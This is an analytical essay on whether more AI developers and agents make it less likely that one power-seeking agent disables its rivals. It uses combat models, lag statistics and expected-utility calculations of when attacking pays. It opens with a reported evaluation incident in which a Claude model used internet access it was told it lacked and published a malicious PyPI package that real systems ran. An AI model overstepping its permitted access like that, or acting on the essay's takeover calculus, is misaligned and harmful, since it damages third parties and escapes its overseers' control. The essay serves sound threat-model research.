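An incident in 2026 shows how little effort each target can take. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Mythos 5, one of its Claude models, had to break into a fictional company. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist, so it wrote a malicious package under that name and published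 it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Almost all the model's effort came before it published the package. To publish, it needed a registry account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't get a phone number or raise money for one, but it eventually found an email provider that worked. After publication, each additional system that ran the package took no extra effort.

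Running code on 15 computers is much less than disabling 15 agents, though. Anthropic describes further access at only one organisation, a security company whose scanner had installed the package automatically, and the model hadn't known that the company existed. The model also believed it was inside a simulation, so the incident is evidence about the effort needed to reach many systems but little evidence about any wish to dominate them. A shared method can also fail everywhere at once. PyPI's security systems removed the package, which closed that route to all future victims.

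In another of the three incidents, a different model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application using well-known techniques. Trying each target took little effort, but the model needed to find only one weak one to succeed. An agent seeking dominance cannot limit itself to weak targets in this way.

The number of rivals that share a vulnerability may therefore matter more than the total number of rivals. For example, suppose an agent attacks twenty rivals and needs 5 days to find a method for each design, plus 1 day to attack each rival. If the rivals use two designs between them, the campaign takes 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 days. If every rival has its own design, it takes 20 × 5 + 20 = 120 days.

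### Lanchester's square law

An attacker can copy a method of intrusion for free, but it cannot use the same processor or the same robot in two places at once. For resources like these, the classic model comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who worked it out during the First World War. MacKay (2018), in *Lanchester models of mixed & multilateral fights*, sets out the equations. Each side destroys enemy units in proportion to its own numbers. If the attacker has force x and a rival has force y, then

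dx/dt = −b × y

dy/dt = −a × x

where a is the rate at which one unit of the attacker's force destroys the rival's, and b is the rate in the other direction. As the fight goes on, a × x² falls at the rate 2abxy. So does b × y². The difference between them therefore never changes:

a × x² − b × y² = constant

This is the square law. The attacker wins if the difference is positive at the start. When both sides are equally effective, a winner that starts with x against y ends with √(x² − y²). For example, a force of 5 destroys a force of 3 and has 4 left.

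Now let the attacker face n rivals of force y each, all equally effective. If it fights them one at a time while the others stand by, each victory takes y² off the square of its force. It beats all of them if x² > n × y², or

x > √n × y

If n rivals, each with force y, fight an attacker together, their combined force is n × y, and the attacker's force x must exceed that. The attacker needs the same amount if it divides its force into n equal parts and sends one against each rival, because each part must exceed y.

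An attacker facing four rivals, each with a force of 10, needs a force of more than 20 to beat them one at a time and more than 40 to beat them all at once. If it starts with 25 and fights them one at a time, it has about 22.9 left after the first fight, 20.6 after the second, 18.0 after the third and 15 after the fourth. If it fights all four at once, it loses everything and the rivals keep about 31 of their combined 40.

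Better weapons can make up for smaller numbers, but the advantage must be large. An attacker facing n rivals, with no more force than each of them, must be more than n times as effective per unit to beat them one at a time, and more than n² times as effective to beat them together. For ten rivals, these thresholds are 10 and 100 times, respectively.

Under the square law, the effect of extra rivals also depends on where their force comes from. A newcomer that brings its own force makes the attacker's task harder, but dividing a fixed total among more rivals can make it easier. For example, four rivals of force 10 and sixteen rivals of force 2.5 both have a total force of 40. An attacker that fights them one at a time needs a force of more than 20 to beat the four, but only more than 10 (4 × 2.5) to beat the sixteen. If the rivals all fight together, the attacker needs more than 40 in both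 cases.

The lower figure applies only if the other rivals stay out of the fighting. They will stay out if they haven't finished their takeoff or don't notice it happening. But they may unite, which would raise the requirement to the sum of their forces. An attacker that could use what it captured from each defeated rival would need less force than the square law implies.

### A war with many sides

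In Lanchester's original model there are two sides. Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018), in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, extend it to any number of players who may all fight each other. Player i has force x_i and destroys player j's force at the rate θ_ij per unit. At every moment it decides what fraction α_ij of its firepower to aim at each opponent, and the fractions add up to one. Player j therefore loses force at the rate

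α_1j × θ_1j × x_1 + α_2j × θ_2j × x_2 + …

with one term for every player except j. Each player wants to finish with as much force as possible and to leave its opponents with as little as possible.

The authors call a player dominant if it is strong enough to defeat all the others even when they aim everything at it. To find out whether player 1 is dominant, number its rivals from 2 to n so that the product θ_1i × θ_i1 never decreases from one to the next. Player 1 is dominant exactly when

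x_1² > Σ (θ_i1 / θ_1i) × x_i² + 2 × Σ (θ_i1 / θ_1j) × x_i × x_j

The first sum runs over all rivals, and the second over all pairs of rivals with i smaller than j. A dominant player's best plan is to attack only the last rival in this order until it is destroyed, then the one before it, and so on. The product is highest for rivals that do a lot of damage and are easy to damage. So even when all its rivals attack it, the strongest player does at least as well by concentrating its attack as by spreading it.

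When all the rates θ are equal, the condition reduces to

x_1 > x_2 + x_3 + … + x_n

so a player is dominant if it holds more than half of all the force. Among players with forces of 20, 9 and 8, the first is dominant because 20 is more than 17, and it would end the war with about 10.5. If a fourth player arrives with a force of 5, the others have 22 and nobody is dominant. But if the original 17 belonged to ten players instead of two, the first player would still be dominant. Only the rivals' total force counts in this version, however many of them there are.

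If no player is dominant at the start, nobody wins. Whenever one player gets close to dominance, the others gain by aiming more of their fire at it, which keeps it from becoming dominant. Kress and colleagues show that the players can always distribute their fire so that all the forces shrink towards zero in the same proportion, and that no player can escape this stalemate by changing only its own plan. Several players persist while the war lasts, but the end is neither unipolar nor multipolar because nobody has any power left.

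The paper also solves a version in which a player keeps its full firepower until it is destroyed. This version might better fit an agent whose main weapon is a method of intrusion, since the agent would still have the method after losing half its computers. For four equal rivals, the table gives the force that an attacker must exceed, calculated from each set of equations and expressed as a multiple of one rival's force.

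| How the attacker meets four equal rivals | Firepower falls with losses | Full firepower until destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, while the others stand by | 2 | 4 |
| All four fight back, and it aims at one at a time | 4 | 10 |
| All four fight back, and it divides its fire equally | 4 | 16 |

The 10 is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, because four rivals fire at the attacker while it destroys the first, three while it destroys the second, and so on. If it divides its fire, all four keep firing until the end. In this version, the attacker takes much more damage when it divides its effort than when it concentrates it.

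### How far the war model fits AI agents

The division of fire is the part of the model that carries over best to AI agents. An agent can't use the same computing power against two rivals at once, but it could probably redirect that power much faster than an army can move. The model's stalemate depends on fast redirection, because players have to turn against whoever is getting ahead. *Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat* (Kress, Caulkins and colleagues, 2017) studies three players who must instead fix their shares of fire in advance. One of them then usually wins, and a player too weak to win can sometimes determine which of the other two does.

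The gradual attrition in Lanchester's model applies poorly to the agents in the lag-attack-defence model, because Lanchester's players have no defence except destroying whoever is shooting at them. Kress, Lin and MacKay point out that in models of missile exchanges, strong enough defences can prevent all losses. Agents with good defences could therefore coexist without wearing each other down, so mutual annihilation is the paper's least transferable result.

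All the players are also ready from the start, and none can grow much during the war. An agent that doubled its computing power every few weeks might become dominant during the war even if it wasn't at the start. The paper's result still holds with small reinforcements, but only if they leave every player below the threshold. The paper names an effective unconventional weapon as the kind of shock that could end a stalemate, and a decisive strategic advantage would be a shock of that kind.

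The stalemate arises because players who can't win still want to destroy their opponents. If each player cares only about reducing its own losses, the weakest often does well because the stronger ones target each other. MacKay describes three duellists who hit with probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, shoot in random order and always aim at the better of their two opponents. Their chances of being the last survivor are 8/27, 9/27 and 10/27, so the worst shot has the best chance. An AI agent that wanted only to be left alone to pursue its goals might behave more like a duellist than like a player in the war model.

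The authors had the Syrian civil war in mind and speculated that Russian support might make the Assad government dominant. The government fell in December 2024. One war can't refute such an abstract model, but this outcome is a reason to trust the model's arithmetic about divided forces more than the forecasts drawn from it.

### When investment per target falls

An attacker that divides its effort among several rivals spends less on each, but this may not always weaken it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on this paper for their point that heavy investment can reverse an attacker's advantage.

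Their model of cyberattacks has a system with N flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are each measured by how many flaws they find on average, and the two searches are independent. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. For efforts up to N,

expected number of usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender put in equal effort, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws when each side's effort is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 0.9 again when it is 9. When it is 10, the attacker has no usable flaws because the defender has found them all.

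The implication for a leader with many rivals depends on whose investment falls. If the newcomers bring their own resources, only the leader has to divide its effort. With an effort of 5 on each side and ten flaws per system, the leader expects 2.5 usable flaws against a single rival, but only 0.625 in each of four. In this case, having more rivals hurts the leader, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect.

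Suppose instead that all the agents draw on one limited pool, such as the world's supply of advanced chips, which allows a total effort of 20. With two agents, each has 10, so the rival finds all ten of its own flaws and the leader cannot win. With five agents, each has 4. The leader divides its effort among four rivals and finds one flaw in each. Each rival finds four of its own ten flaws, so a flaw the leader finds is usable with probability 0.6. The leader's chance of having a usable flaw in all four rivals is therefore 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. Adding agents makes dominance possible in this case because each defender has less effort available to find its own flaws.

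With a smaller pool of effort, adding agents hurts the leader. If the total effort is 10, two agents have 5 each, and the leader almost certainly finds at least one flaw that its only rival has missed. Five agents have 2 each. The leader then has a 0.5 chance of finding a flaw in any one rival and a 0.8 chance that the rival has missed it, so it succeeds against all four with probability (0.5 × 0.8)⁴ ≈ 0.03. More agents therefore help the leader if defenders were finding nearly every flaw, and hurt it if they were missing many.

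Nobody knows which of these cases would apply to powerful AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more in computer security, and notes that AI has so far mostly sped up or scaled up existing methods of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, which would favour defenders. However, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the security researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complicated ones. In the formula, this means a larger N. If the number of flaws rises from ten to twenty, a defender that finds ten of them goes from perfectly safe to half exposed.

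The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion, where the defender spreads its troops along a border while the attacker concentrates on a few points. If the border has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and the attacker needs more than a two-to-one advantage to break through, a defender with 5 units can stop an equal attacker by placing half a unit at each point. If both sides have only 2.5 units, the defender has a quarter of a unit at each point, and the attacker can break through with 1 unit. For agents that fight with robots or drones, thinner forces on both sides could again favour attack.

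However, the pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every possible route, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is feasible against missiles. In their missile model, each interceptor has a fixed chance of stopping the missile it targets, and the defender divides its interceptors equally among the incoming missiles. If that chance is 50% and every missile that gets through hits its target, 20 missiles fired at a ship with 20 interceptors produce an average of 10 hits. If the same 20 missiles are divided equally among four ships with 20 interceptors each, four interceptors target each missile. Each ship then takes an average of 5 × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.3 hits, which is 32 times fewer than when one ship faces all 20 missiles.

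## How more developers shorten the leader's head start

In the examples of divided effort, the spacing between rivals was fixed, but it probably depends on the number of developers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take from Bostrom the idea that more AI projects mean smaller gaps in capability between them, so the second-place project is closer behind the leader. If this is right, the number of agents matters even in the simple case where the leader only has to beat its closest rival.

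### When developers finish at random times

Suppose N developers are each trying to build an agent that can begin its takeoff. The times they need are independent and exponentially distributed, each with a mean of 24 months. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, a developer that has worked for a year without success still needs another 24 months on average.

When the first developer finishes, the other N − 1 are still working, and the lag is the shortest of their remaining times. The chance that one of them is still working t months later is e^(−t/24). The chance that all of them are is this number multiplied by itself N − 1 times, or e^(−(N − 1)t/24). That is another exponential distribution, with

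mean lag = 24 / (N − 1) months

Suppose an attack takes 5 months and a defence takes 1, so the leader needs a lag of more than 4 months. The chance of such a lag is e^(−4(N − 1)/24). The last column of the table shows the chance if the attack takes only 2 months, so a lag of 1 month is enough.

| Number of developers | Mean lag | Chance of a lag above 4 months | Chance of a lag above 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
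| 2 | 24 months | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 6 months | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 13 | 2 months | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 1 month | 0.02 | 0.37 |

In this model, doubling the number of rivals has the same effect as doubling the head start the leader needs. If defending takes at least as long as attacking, the leader needs no minimum head start, and adding more developers doesn't help the closest rival.

Adding developers also brings the later rivals closer to the leader. With five developers, the other four finish on average 6, 14, 26 and 50 months after the leader. A leader that attacks them one at a time, spending 5 months on each, would strike in months 5, 10, 15 and 20, before the average rival in each position has its defence ready. With thirteen developers, the closest three rivals finish on average about 2, 4 and 7 months after the leader, so the leader would typically be too late for all three.

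The exponential distribution probably exaggerates the lags. Developers use similar chips and read much of the same research, so a delay for one is often a delay for all. Suppose every developer needs the same 20 months, followed by a random wait that averages 4 months. Each developer's mean time is still 24 months, but the mean lag falls to 4 / (N − 1) months. With two developers, the chance of a lag above 4 months falls from 0.85 to 0.37. The lag depends on how much the developers differ from one another, so even a long project can end in a near tie if they differ little.

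The leader's head start is longer when developers are unequal. If two strong developers each have a mean finishing time of 24 months and eleven weak ones each have a mean of 240, a strong developer that finishes first leads by about 11 months on average, compared with 2 months over twelve equal rivals. Counting companies therefore overstates how crowded the field is if most of them have little chance of finishing soon.

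A new developer can also lengthen the lag by finishing first. If two developers would finish in months 10 and 12, the lag is 2 months, but a newcomer that finishes in month 4 makes it 6 months. In the exponential model, this happens too rarely to stop the average lag from falling.

### The gap between the best and the second best

The calculation so far concerns when each developer crosses a fixed threshold. But a decisive strategic advantage may depend instead on the gap in capability between agents on a given date, and adding developers doesn't always shrink that gap.

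Suppose each developer's capability score is drawn independently from the same distribution. The table gives the expected gap between the best and second-best scores, with each distribution scaled so that two developers are 10 points apart on average.

| Distribution of scores | 2 developers | 5 developers | 13 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a maximum | 10 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Normal | 10 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
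| Exponential | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pareto, with exponent 2 | 10 | 15.2 | 24.2 |

If scores have a maximum, the top scores get closer together just below it as the number of developers grows. For N developers, if every score from 0 to 30 is equally likely, the expected gap between the top two is 30 / (N + 1). Similarly, the earliest finishing times get closer together as more developers compete, because nobody can finish before starting.

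With an exponential distribution, the average gap between the best and second-best scores is the same however many developers there are. This again follows from the distribution's lack of memory, which means that the average gap doesn't depend on how high the second-best score is.

The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, which means that extreme scores are fairly common. With an exponent of 2, doubling a score only cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter. The best score is then on average twice the second best, however many developers there are. Adding developers raises the second-best score, so it also widens the gap between the two in points.

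Bostrom's point that more developers fill the gaps between competitors is most reliable for the middle of the field, but the leader's advantage depends on the gap between first and second place. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise part of this problem, noting that if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps, the second agent to make a jump might do so long after the first.

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of making such a jump in a given year. The chance that exactly one of them does is N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N − 1), which is about 0.10 for two developers, 0.20 for five and 0.35 for thirteen. It peaks at about 0.38 with twenty developers and then falls, because it becomes more likely that two or more will jump in the same year. So when progress depends on rare breakthroughs, adding developers to a small field makes it more likely that one of them gets far ahead.

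Even a large lead in capability can be brief if the breakthrough behind it is easy to copy. Whether the leader has time to attack depends on how soon a rival could make the same jump.

### Lags between current AI models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

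The seven-week figure doesn't measure the lag between developers, because a company's new model can overtake its own earlier one. On Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead in March 2026 and lost it in April to GPT-5.5 Pro, another OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed GPT-5.4 Pro's score at the end of May, twelve weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro's release. That twelve-week lag is approximate, because the two scores differ by only 0.4 points and each has an uncertainty range of about ten.

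The shorter leads since 2024 fit the idea that the leader is less far ahead when there are more developers. They don't isolate the effect of the number of developers, though, because models also spend less time in the lead when companies release new ones more often.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give some idea of how far behind a newcomer might start. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

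These figures are backward-looking. A lag of four months means that closed models had today's open-weight ability four months ago, whereas the lag in the timing model is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. The analyst yaroslavvb (2026) gives an example from another index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to match it.

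The two lags can differ a lot. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An open-weight developer that improved at OpenAI's pace would therefore need about twice the measured four months to close the gap.

These lags all come from comparing publicly released models on benchmarks. A company may use a model privately for months before releasing it, and a lead on mathematics or programming tests may not mean a lead in the ability to disable a rival. Still, if a twelve-week lag persisted until agents could attack each other, the leader in the example with a 5-month attack and a 1-month defence would narrowly fail.

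### Attack and defence times

Attack and defence times are much harder to measure than lags, because nobody has observed one powerful AI agent permanently disabling another. The nearest equivalents come from ordinary computer security. Time to exploit is how long attackers take to use a software flaw after it becomes public, and time to patch is how long organisations take to install the repair. Even if exploits usually arrive before patches, attacking may not be faster than defending, and the leader may still need a head start.

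That conclusion is premature. Time to exploit probably understates attack time, because exploiting one flaw is only a small part of disabling an agent that has backups in several places. Time to patch also understates defence time, because installing one patch leaves every other flaw open. The leader's chances depend on the difference between attack time and defence time, and we don't know which is understated more. An agent facing destruction also might not delay updates for fear of breaking something, as human organisations do.

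Attack-and-defence hacking contests are a closer match, because each team has to protect its own software while breaking into everyone else's. If AI agents compete, the results could show whether the same system finds flaws in other teams' software faster than it repairs its own. But all the teams start together, so no team has a head start. The organisers also choose flaws that a team can find within hours, and a team that loses control of its server can usually recover and keep playing. So even if a contest showed whether attack or defence is faster for small programs, we couldn't use the result to estimate how many days or months either would take when the target is a rival's data centres.

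Evidence from incidents has similar limits. PyPI removed the malicious package created by Anthropic's model within about an hour, but it was dealing with only one package and already had systems for detecting malicious ones.

### Whether a short lead can be enough

The leader's head start only has to exceed the difference between attack time and defence time. If an attack takes 6 days and a defence 3, as in the examples of divided effort, a lead of more than 3 days is enough. If finishing times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 months, it would then take about 170 rivals to reduce the leader's chance to one half, assuming that the leader doesn't have to divide its effort. So if attacks take days, adding developers hardly affects the outcome by shortening the head start. Measured lags of several weeks would be more than enough in that case, but too short if attacks take many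 months.

Bostrom's example of a six-month lead suggests another way a short lead might suffice. The final phase in his example lasts three months, so any lead longer than that would let the leader reach strong superintelligence before its follower reached the crossover point. Under the exponential model, the chance of such a lead is 0.88 with two developers, 0.61 with five and 0.22 with thirteen. A faster final phase can offset the larger number of developers. If it took only half a month, the chance with thirteen would be 0.78.

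The argument depends on growth speeding up. If two agents both double their capability every six months, an agent with a six-month lead is always twice as capable as the other. If the doubling time falls to one month while the lead stays at six months, the leader becomes 2⁶ = 64 times as capable. With a two-month lead, the average for thirteen developers in the earlier example, it becomes four times as capable. The follower goes through the same acceleration later, so if growth then slows down, the ratio shrinks again, and the leader has to use its advantage before that happens.

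Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead fades and when it compounds. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gap x in the quality of their AI and the gap z in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start is over, and as long as hardware isn't a constraint, the gaps change according to

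dx/dt = λₓ × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x + λ_z × z

If λₓ is negative, knowledge spreads to the follower and the quality gap tends to close by itself. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader to build still better AI, as in an intelligence explosion. λ_z does the same for the gap in use, and is always negative in the simulations. β is how much the leader learns from using its AI more widely, and ρ is how much better AI increases its use. Both gaps close over time if

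λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓ × λ_z > β × ρ

For example, let both λs be −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even without an intelligence explosion.

The length of the head start doesn't appear in these conditions. As a result, about 20% of runs in Sytsma's simulations, which draw the parameters at random from wide ranges, converge whether the head start lasts 3 months or 24. A longer head start mainly makes the divergence more severe. The share of runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years rises from 46% with a 3-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one when investment responds quickly, and from 39% to 58% when it responds slowly.

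A simplified calculation shows why a small initial lead can become very large only a few years after a bigger one does. If only λₓ matters and it has the highest value in the simulations, 0.5 per year, a 13% lead in AI quality takes about seven years to become a hundredfold lead, while a lead of 2.7 to 1 takes about three. The second lead starts eight times as large on a logarithmic scale, but it becomes a hundredfold lead only about four years sooner.

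However, these results depend partly on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ. The simulations draw λₓ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five runs in eight have a self-reinforcing quality gap by assumption. Those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The simulations are therefore better evidence about what would follow from an intelligence explosion than about how likely a lasting lead is.

The follower's chance to respond also depends on whether an intelligence explosion drives the gap. In one set of simulations, the follower intervenes once the leader's income is five times its own, for example by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips. The strongest version of this policy prevents a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 12% of those with one.

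The most relevant result for AI agents is that a lead of a few months can be enough if progress feeds on itself. But the hundredfold gaps with an intelligence explosion take about ten years on average to appear, which gives followers a long time to build a defence. A much poorer agent that already has a working defence might also survive. Because the model has only two economies, it can't show whether extra developers would make knowledge spread faster, which would lower λₓ and help the followers.

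### Copying, theft and sabotage

*Against racing to AGI* argues that being slightly ahead may give no decisive advantage, partly because a follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. It cites Miles Brundage and Werner, who argue that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation.

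The same paper draws on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe for a military version of the argument. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, the leader must keep its software lead long enough for factories to build them. If robotics advances slowly, building the weapons could take longer than a rival needs to catch up. The argument is weaker if the leader could win by hacking alone, or could quickly invent a weapon that needs little manufacturing.

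Theft could remove most of a lead at once. The paper puts AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level security scale, while withstanding the most determined operations by well-resourced states requires level 5. According to the paper, companies' security is very unlikely to improve within a few months.

The leader's head start is only as long as its lead over its closest rival, so the number of rivals matters. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of stealing the leader's model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.34 with four rivals and 0.72 with twelve. The thief also needs the hardware and skill to run the model and improve it, so small developers would add less to this risk. A theft helps the thief only if the thief then has enough time to prepare a defence before the leader attacks.

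*Against racing to AGI* also predicts that states that fear being left behind will consider sabotage or military strikes on data centres, which could halt a project almost immediately. With more rivals, more of them might try to slow the leader down. But the leader could also use sabotage to extend its head start over the developer in second place.

### Merging Western projects into one

If more developers shorten the lag, merging developers should lengthen it. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines such a merger. Pooling the West's computing power might speed up its AI development and give the United States a longer lead over China. That could also reduce racing, since a country with a longer lead can slow down later and still stay ahead.

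Forethought doubts that merging Western AI projects would increase their lead over China much. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the Western model, or obstructing American development, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The merged Western project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several competing ones. It would probably be harder to steal from, but it would be a more attractive target.

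For the chance of a unipolar outcome, however, the lead over China is only part of the story. Take four Western developers and one Chinese one, each with an exponential finishing time that averages 24 months. As before, the chance that whoever finishes first has a lead of more than 4 months is 0.51. Now merge the four Western developers into a project that works four times as fast as each did, with a mean of 6 months. The West still finishes first with probability 0.8, and when it does, its average lead over China is still 24 months. But the other Western developers, which used to be the most likely close rivals, are gone. The chance of a lead above 4 months becomes

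0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.51 ≈ 0.78

If China responds by doubling its speed, the chance falls to about 0.65, which is still higher than before the merger. So a merger could make a unipolar outcome more likely without increasing the Western lead over China.

Forethought worries most about who would control the merged project. With no Western competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to others. This would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Rules could require the project to share access and accept outside checks, but a powerful project could abandon those rules more easily than it could escape competition. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain.

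Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer multipolar outcomes, but they don't conclude that the world should have more AI projects. More projects would shorten the leader's head start, but they would also make it less likely that humanity would decide never to build power-seeking AI agents, and harder to detect and disable any that exist.

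## How more rivals change the decision to attack

In the simplest timing model, the leader attacks automatically. An agent that weighs its options might hold back because the attack could fail or because it has better uses for its resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore give each agent probabilities and utilities (numbers for how much it values each outcome), and assume that it chooses the act with the highest expected utility. They claim that, in this version of the model, having more potential attackers makes defending more attractive than attacking.

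### The chance of success that makes an attack worthwhile

Start with a leader that can either attack every rival or leave them all alone. Let V be its utility for disabling every rival, S its utility for not attacking, and F its utility for an attack that fails. If an attack succeeds with probability p, attacking pays when

p × V + (1 − p) × F > S

which rearranges to

p > (S − F) / (V − F)

Suppose victory is worth 100, not attacking 60 and a failed attack 40. Attacking is then the leader's better choice only if its chance of success is above 20/60, or one third. If it has an independent 0.8 chance of beating each rival, its chance of beating all of them is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.410 with four rivals and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 with five, so it attacks four rivals but not five.

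Because the leader can choose not to attack, the chance of a unipolar outcome drops suddenly instead of declining gradually as rivals are added. With four rivals, the chance is 0.41. With five, an attack would still have a 0.33 chance of success, but the leader no longer attacks, so the chance of a unipolar outcome falls to zero.

These utilities are invented, but their order follows Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who rank victory far above not attacking because it removes everyone who might interfere with the agent's goals. They rank a failed attack below not attacking because it wastes resources and might lead to retaliation or the loss of trade. The table shows that the size of the penalty for failure matters a great deal for a leader with the same 0.8 chance of defeating each rival.

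| Utility of a failed attack | Success probability needed | Most rivals the leader would attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above 0 | No limit |
| 55 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 2 |

If failure carries no penalty, any chance of success is enough to justify an attack, however many rivals there are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the penalty might grow with the number of agents, since more of them could impose sanctions on a failed attacker. If each rival's sanctions take 5 points off the 60, a failed attack on ten rivals is worth only 10 points. The leader would then need a success probability of 0.56, but its actual chance is 0.11.

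Another suggestion is to build agents that gain little from sole control, for example by making them care much less about the distant future. If victory is worth 70 instead of 100, the leader needs a two-thirds chance of success to justify an attack, so it would attack one rival but not two.

The model ignores the value of partial success, which would make attacking more attractive. Suppose a failed attack is worth 40 plus 3 for each rival disabled. Against five rivals, the expected utility of attacking then rises from 59.7 to 66.7, which is enough to make the leader attack. Its chance of dominance is still only 0.33, and the most likely result is a multipolar outcome with fewer survivors.

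### Adding the option to defend

Leaving rivals alone is risky if they might attack. Suppose an undefended agent gets 60 if nobody attacks it and 0 if somebody does, and each rival independently attacks with probability 0.05. Doing nothing is then worth 60 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 46 on average with five rivals and 60 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 36 with ten. If a failed attack leaves the agent with 40, even a failed attack is better than doing nothing when there are ten rivals, but not when there are five. So if agents cannot defend themselves, adding rivals can make attacking more attractive.

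This changes if the agent can use a defence that stops every attack but lowers its payoff by 5 points, to 55, however many rivals there are. Defending is then better than doing nothing if the overall chance of being attacked is above 5/60, or about 0.083. A single rival would have to attack with at least that probability to justify the defence, but with ten rivals it is enough if each attacks with a probability of about 0.009. Many agents can therefore justify a defence even if each is very unlikely to attack, which is what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mean when they say that having more agents favours defending.

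Whether the leader defends instead of attacking also depends on the value of a failed attack. If victory is worth 100, a failed attack 40 and a defence 55, the leader prefers to defend whenever its chance of victory is below 15/60 = 0.25. It would attack six rivals (0.26) but not seven (0.21). However, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rate a failed attack about as highly as a successful defence, since both leave the agent alive among hostile rivals. If both are worth 55, attacking is better against any number of rivals, because the leader gets at least 55 and might get 100. They make the same argument about two agents to explain why a leader is unlikely to defend.

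Having more rivals therefore gives an agent that knows it is ahead no reason to hold back, unless a failed attack is clearly worse than a successful defense. Agents that are unsure of their position face a further danger in attacking.

### Not knowing who is ahead

An agent has positional uncertainty when it doesn't know whether it is ahead of its rivals or behind them. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, an agent is sure that it and its only rival are six months apart but doesn't know which is ahead, so it gives equal probability to the rival's lag being 6 and −6. If an attack takes 5 months and a defence takes 1, the agent's attack beats a defending rival if the agent is ahead (5 < 1 + 6) and fails if it is behind (5 > 1 − 6). If the agent is behind and the rival also attacks, the rival disables it before its own attack is ready.

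More agents make both problems worse. If N agents don't know who is ahead, each has a 1/N chance of being the leader, and as N grows, each expects more rivals to be ahead of it.

Suppose each of the other agents attacks with probability 0.5 and otherwise defends. An agent that attacks always disables later agents that also attack, and has a 0.8 chance of disabling each later agent that defends. Attacks on earlier agents that defend always fail. Victory is worth 100, a successful defence 55, a failed attack 40 and being disabled 0. An agent that neither attacks nor defends gets 60 if nobody attacks.

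With two agents, an attacker that turns out to be ahead wins with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, for an expected utility of 94. An attacker that turns out to be behind is equally likely to be disabled or merely to fail, for an expected utility of 20. The average for attacking is 57. A defender gets 55 if it is ahead. If it is behind, the leader disables it with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so its expected utility is 33. The average for defending is 44. The table extends the calculation to more agents.

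| Number of agents | Chance of being the leader | Attack | Defend | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 57 | 44 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 40 | 37 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 30 | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 23 | 28 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

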